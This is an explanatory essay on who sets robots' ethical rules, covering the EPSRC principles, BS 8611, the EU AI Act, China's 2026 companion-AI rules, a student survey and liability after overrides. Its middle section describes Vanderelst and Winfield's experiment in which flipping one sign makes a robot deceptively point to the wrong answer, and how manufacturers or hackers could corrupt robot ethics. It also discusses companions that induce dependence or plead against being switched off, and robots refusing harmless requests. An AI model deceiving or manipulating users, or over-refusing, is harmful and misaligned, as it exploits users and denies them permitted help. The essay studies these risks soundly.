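In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences to discuss robotics. The group wrote five principles, which appeared online in 2011 and later in a journal as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). People often call them the EPSRC principles, after the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Unlike Asimov's laws, they are rules for the people who design, sell and use robots.

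Under the fourth principle, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Boden and colleagues had in mind a manufacturer who claims that a toy has needs so that an owner attached to it will spend money on them. They allow a robot to give an impression of real intelligence if anyone who owns or interacts with it can find out what it is, and perhaps its purpose.

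The principles support both sides in Nina's home. The commentary says an owner sometimes has to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot to play with a child. But because Nina interacts with the robot, she should be able to find out what it really is and, arguably, that it reports on her. Under the second principle, designers and operators should also comply with existing privacy law as far as is practicable.

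The principles have no legal force, and the group wrote that it did not intend them as "hard-and-fast laws". Joanna Bryson, who helped draft them, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) that nobody had required the group to produce anything, and that the academics wanted something to show for their time. She thinks there should be a way to examine and update the principles. The group had plenty of expertise, but nobody had elected it, so its authority depends on the quality of its arguments.

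The fourth principle is also hard to apply. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021), in *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots*, point out that it does not specify what counts as deceptive behaviour or who decides whether a user is vulnerable. They recommend designing every interaction as if all users were vulnerable, which would protect Nina without anyone having to classify her. However, they also propose that social robots should not mimic human social behaviour at all, a much stricter rule that would exclude many of the robots now used in care homes.

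BS 8611 is a guide to robot ethics from BSI, Britain's standards body. It covers psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. According to van Maris and colleagues, the first edition, from 2016, lists deception as a hazard, intentional or not. That is broader than the fourth principle, which covers only deception that exploits vulnerable users. The Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (2016) reported that the guide also names addiction to robots as a hazard. BSI revised the guide because new types of robots had brought new ethical issues. According to BSI (2023), the current edition gives guidance to designers, managers and operators. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

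IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from an international engineers' association, sets out levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. A buyer could ask a manufacturer which level a robot meets for each group.

### Binding rules in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers robots whose software counts as an AI system. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that do this by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025. Article 50 requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this duty to start on 2 August 2026.

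Neither article fits Nina's case well. She already knows the robot is a machine, and Article 50 does not require anyone to tell her that it reports to her father. Article 5 would help only if the secret reports involved a banned technique and did her significant harm. Article 50 may also do little for a resident with dementia, because the test is what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and she may no longer be one.

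China has written rules for AI companions. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued them jointly and that they took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

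*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarises the main duties. Providers may not induce emotional dependence, or manipulate users' emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and may not prolong a conversation to obstruct someone who wants to leave. A provider would probably break this last rule if its companion pleaded with a child each time she tried to switch it off.

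The Chinese rules also address part of the father's request. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Providers of other companion services must give parents safety alerts and summaries of the child's use. If a user's life is in danger, the provider must contact a guardian or emergency contact. So the father could see a summary of Nina's use, but the provider doesn't have to include her conversations with friends in the same room. Latham & Watkins mention no right for a parent to keep the monitoring secret from the child.

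It is less clear how far the rules apply to robots. The December 2025 draft from China's internet regulator (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) covered "products or services", but the final text refers only to services, according to a Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A companion robot that converses through an online service seems to be covered, since the definition depends on the kind of interaction. Coverage is less certain for a robot that runs all its software on board and has no further link to its maker. The hotel receptionist robot would probably be exempt because the rules exclude customer service.

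China is regulating robots' bodies separately from their conversation. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Han Kun, describes the rules of spring 2026 as layers that cover conversation, virtual figures and embodied machines. The layer for machines includes a system of standards for humanoid robots, covering physical safety and responsibility. A robot that frightens or flatters someone without touching them falls mainly under the rules on conversation.

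In a Chinese university journal article, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for defining terms loosely and not making clear whom the rules regulate. They want the law to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. This would matter for robots, since one company may supply the language model and another the body. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable people by a single criterion, and would add mental condition. The special protections are for minors and older people, so a severely depressed man of forty would not qualify.

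| Rule | Does it bind? | Does it reach robots? |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC principles | No | Yes, the drafters wrote them for robotics |
| BS 8611 | No, it gives guidance | Yes |
| IEEE 7001 | No, it is voluntary | Yes, as autonomous systems |
| EU AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Yes | Yes, if the robot uses an AI system |
| China's rules on human-like interaction | Yes | Probably, if the robot offers continuing emotional interaction |

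The two binding laws carry very different penalties. In the EU, a company that breaks the bans in Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Where other laws set no penalty, the highest fine under the Chinese rules is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), according to Latham & Watkins. The Chinese authorities can also order a company to shut the service down, which would matter far more to a large company than a fine of that size.

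### Standards written by developers

When a robot runs on a language model, the developer has usually answered many ethical questions before the owner switches it on. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, each setting out how the company wants its models to behave. At Google DeepMind, Sermanet and colleagues used people's judgements to score robot constitutions. Those people could affect which constitution scored best, but they did not decide the purpose of the rules.

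A published constitution is useful because anyone can read it and complain when a robot breaks it. But the company can rewrite it, and readers cannot vote on it or appeal against it. Suppose Nina's robot came with a rule against secretly reporting on members of the household. If enough parents complained, the company could drop the rule in the next software update, and Nina might never find out. Companies could announce such changes in advance and let an outside panel that includes teenagers block any that affect children. The panel would have real authority only if the company could not dismiss it for disagreeing.

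A law can also give outsiders a formal role. Under the Chinese rules, a provider must assess the safety of a companion service before launch and send a report to the provincial regulator, and app stores must check that the provider has done so. This makes the company accountable to the state but not necessarily to users, whose interests may differ. The rules also require training data to conform to "socialist core values".

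The developer also has powers that don't have to be written into a constitution. van Maris and colleagues describe the case of Jibo, a small social robot for the home. When the company behind Jibo was about to switch off its servers, the robot told its owners that spending time with them had been a pleasure. According to van Maris and colleagues, the owners knew that the goodbye came from the developers, but people who saw recordings of it on social media lacked that information. Although the owners had bought the robots, the company decided when the service would end and what the robots would say about it.

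### What 268 students accepted

Surveys can show where people disagree about how social machines should behave. In *A principlist-based study of the ethical design and acceptability of artificial social agents*, Richards, Vythilingam and Formosa (2023) asked 268 students at an Australian university to rate designs for social robots and on-screen characters on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The students read about three agents and talked to a fourth, an on-screen study guide called Sam.

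| Design | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant explains its recommendations | 5.51 | 1.34 |
| An assistant organises a busy professional's day | 5.40 | 1.32 |
| A therapist program reports a user it thinks is suicidal, against his wishes | 4.23 | 1.82 |
| Sam pretends to remember being a student | 3.93 | 1.82 |
| An assistant answers personal messages automatically | 2.66 | 1.61 |
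| A doll replies for a shy girl of eight in a chat group | 2.41 | 1.39 |
| A doll uses data and algorithms to work out suitable careers for the girl | 1.92 | 1.21 |

The students mostly liked help that left people in control and disliked agents that acted in someone's name. Their ratings were almost the same when they imagined someone close to them as the user. The therapist program is most like Nina's case, and the students were divided about it even though a life might have been at stake. This suggests they would have been less willing to accept reports based on a father's vague worry, although nobody asked them.

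An average near 4 can mean that most people don't care or that they disagree strongly with each other. If answers were spread evenly over all seven points, the standard deviation would be 2. For the therapist and for Sam's memories it was 1.82, so opinions were widely spread. In the comments about Sam, one student thought the false memories didn't matter because Sam was trying to be engaging, while another found it "very unsettling for a program to pretend to be human".

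Richards and colleagues also tried to use people's general values, such as tolerance or a wish for power, to predict which ethical principles they would put first. If this worked, a robot could adapt to its owner's values after a short questionnaire. They report that their model explains 99.5% of the principles. But that figure is no evidence that the method works, because it is the sum of the values' relative importance weights, which normally add up to about 100% however badly a model predicts.

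Even a perfect survey would not settle who has authority over Nina's robot. The result would depend on whom the researchers asked, and they asked mostly first-year psychology students. A larger sample would not solve the problem. Suppose half of all people want the robot to report everything Nina says and half want it to report nothing. The average answer would be to report half of what she says, which nobody wants. A majority vote would avoid that compromise, but it would count a stranger's opinion as much as Nina's, although only she has to live with the result.

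Surveys are better used as evidence for whoever has the authority to set a robot's ethical standards. If a survey showed that people dislike agents speaking in their name, a legislature could require robots to ask first. Legislators would still have to give reasons for the rule, and voters could remove them if it turned out badly. Voters would have no such recourse if survey averages set the rule directly.

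Differences between countries raise the same problem on a larger scale. The students in this study came from several cultural backgrounds, and Richards and colleagues report that the students ranked their general values much as people in 49 cultural groups had elsewhere. But people who share general values can still disagree about what a robot should do. For example, two parents who both value security and independence could reach opposite decisions about monitoring a teenager.

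The laws differ too. China forbids companies to offer minors a virtual partner or family member, while the British principles allow robots to appear to have feelings as long as nobody uses this to exploit vulnerable people. Laws are weak evidence of what most people in a country believe, since small groups write them, but these differences mean that a manufacturer cannot always satisfy every market with one set of rules. It could follow the strictest rule everywhere, but that would let one country's legislators decide for families who never elected them.

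### One changed line of code

Someone without the authority to set a robot's standards may still be able to change them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) show how small the change can be in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They imagine a woman playing a shell game, in which she must guess which cup hides a ball. Her robot can see through the cups and points to the right one whenever she reaches for the wrong one.

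The laboratory experiment used two small humanoid robots, a red one as the woman and a blue one as the assistant. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, and only the blue robot had information about which was correct. About once a second, the blue robot predicted where both robots would end up if it did nothing, walked to either button or pointed to either button. It then scored each outcome and chose the action with the best score.

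An earlier version of the paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), gives the formula. If a robot is predicted to finish *d* metres from the wrong button, its score is

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25))).

Standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and standing a metre away scores more than 0.99. The researchers produced three kinds of behaviour by changing which score the blue robot maximised.

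| Blue robot | Score it maximises | If the red robot heads for the right button | If the red robot heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The red robot's | Does nothing | Points to the right one |
| Competitive | Its own | Goes there and blocks the way | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the red robot's | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

Suppose the red robot is heading for the right button. For the helpful robot, doing nothing scores about 1 and pointing to the wrong button scores 0.08, so it does nothing. For the aggressive robot, a minus sign changes these scores to about −1 and −0.08, so it points to the wrong button, which now has the higher score.

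The aggressive robot attacks no one, but it points to the wrong button because it predicts that the other robot will take this as the correct answer. Doing this to a human partner would be deliberate deception in the sense used earlier.

The experiment shows that such a change is possible but doesn't test how well it would work on people. The red robot was programmed to follow the blue robot's advice, whereas a woman who had lost twice would probably stop listening. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because helping and harming a person both require predictions about her.

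"The Dark Side of Ethical Robots" describes three ways someone could corrupt a robot's ethics. A manufacturer might secretly program the robot to exploit its users. A user or support engineer might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Or a hacker might alter the rules, perhaps for a whole fleet of driverless cars at once.

To prevent bad settings, Vanderelst and Winfield recommend fixing the rules in the software where neither users nor engineers can change them. In Nina's home, this would stop her father from removing a ban on secret reports, but it would also leave the manufacturer, the source of the first risk, in sole control. Someone outside the company therefore needs to inspect the fixed rules. These rules can still allow overrides, since a user can overrule one refusal without changing the rule for later requests.

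Another remedy is for the robot to confirm its rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a robot that failed this check would shut down, which could stop a care robot while it was lifting a patient. In the 2018 version, the robot would carry on without its explicit ethics, so anyone who wanted to remove them might only have to cut its internet connection. A better design would let the robot safely finish what it was doing and then accept only simple, low-risk requests.

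Vanderelst and Winfield also changed their conclusion. In 2016, they still advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation backed them up. By 2018, they had serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, even with strong governance. Winfield writes in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks but was no longer sure.

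One reply is that the danger comes from the robot's ability to predict and influence people, which it would often have anyway. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk whether or not it has ethical rules. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack robots without explicit ethics, but think turning those robots into weapons is much harder. This is plausible for a machine with a few fixed routines, but less so for a language-model robot, which can plan a harmful task as soon as someone describes it.

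Another reply is that designers need not make good conduct depend on a single number. In the experiment, both robots avoided obstacles using a separate program, which the minus sign did not affect. Designers could similarly put a limit on force, a ban on secret recording and a check on the robot's plans in separate parts of the system, so that an attacker would have to change all of them. This would not stop a dishonest manufacturer, which controls every part.

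The argument is strongest for machines such as cars, where one attack could kill many people. It gives less reason to remove a home robot's rule against spying on a teenager, because a hacker who disabled that rule would leave the robot no worse than one built without it.

### Who is liable after an override

When a user overrides a refusal and someone gets hurt, it may be unclear who should pay. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the user accept liability beforehand. Boden and colleagues hold that a robot is never legally responsible and that several people can share liability. This could happen, for example, when an accident results from both a design fault and a user's modifications. They suggest a public register, like the one for cars, so that an injured person can find out whom to approach first.

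Suppose the contractor's robot refuses to take a board from the neighbour's fence. He overrides the refusal and accepts liability, and the neighbour's dog gets out through the gap and causes a car crash. He is plainly at fault, since he knew whose fence it was. The manufacturer might share the blame if the robot had predicted that the dog would escape and did not tell him, because he would have accepted a risk he did not know about. The manufacturer might also share the blame if the robot had accepted the override from a passing child instead.

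The contractor and the manufacturer can agree on how to divide the cost, but the injured driver was not part of that agreement. In many countries, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability for injuries caused by a defective product. The contractor may also have no money to pay the driver. Boden and colleagues mention that the law might require insurance, which would help the driver more than the contractor's promise would.

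To decide such cases, a court would need a record of what the robot refused, the reason it gave, who overrode it and what that person had confirmed. A record of how often the robot refuses harmless requests would also help. If every override transferred liability to the user, the manufacturer would gain by making the robot object to almost everything. Users would get used to dismissing the objections without reading them, and would then be liable for risks they had not noticed. An override should therefore transfer liability only for the specific danger the robot explained.

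A passenger who orders a robot taxi to drive off-road may accept liability for any damage, but Slavkovik and colleagues also ask who owns the taxi. If it belongs to a taxi company, her willingness to pay does not give her the right to put it at risk, so the company has to decide in advance whether passengers may do so.

If Nina's father overrode the robot's refusal to spy on her and accepted liability, his liability would do little for her. She would have to find out about the secret reports and then bring a claim against the parent she lives with and depends on. Money would also be a poor remedy for the loss of her privacy. This is a reason to prohibit owners from ordering secret reporting unless someone outside the family has approved it.
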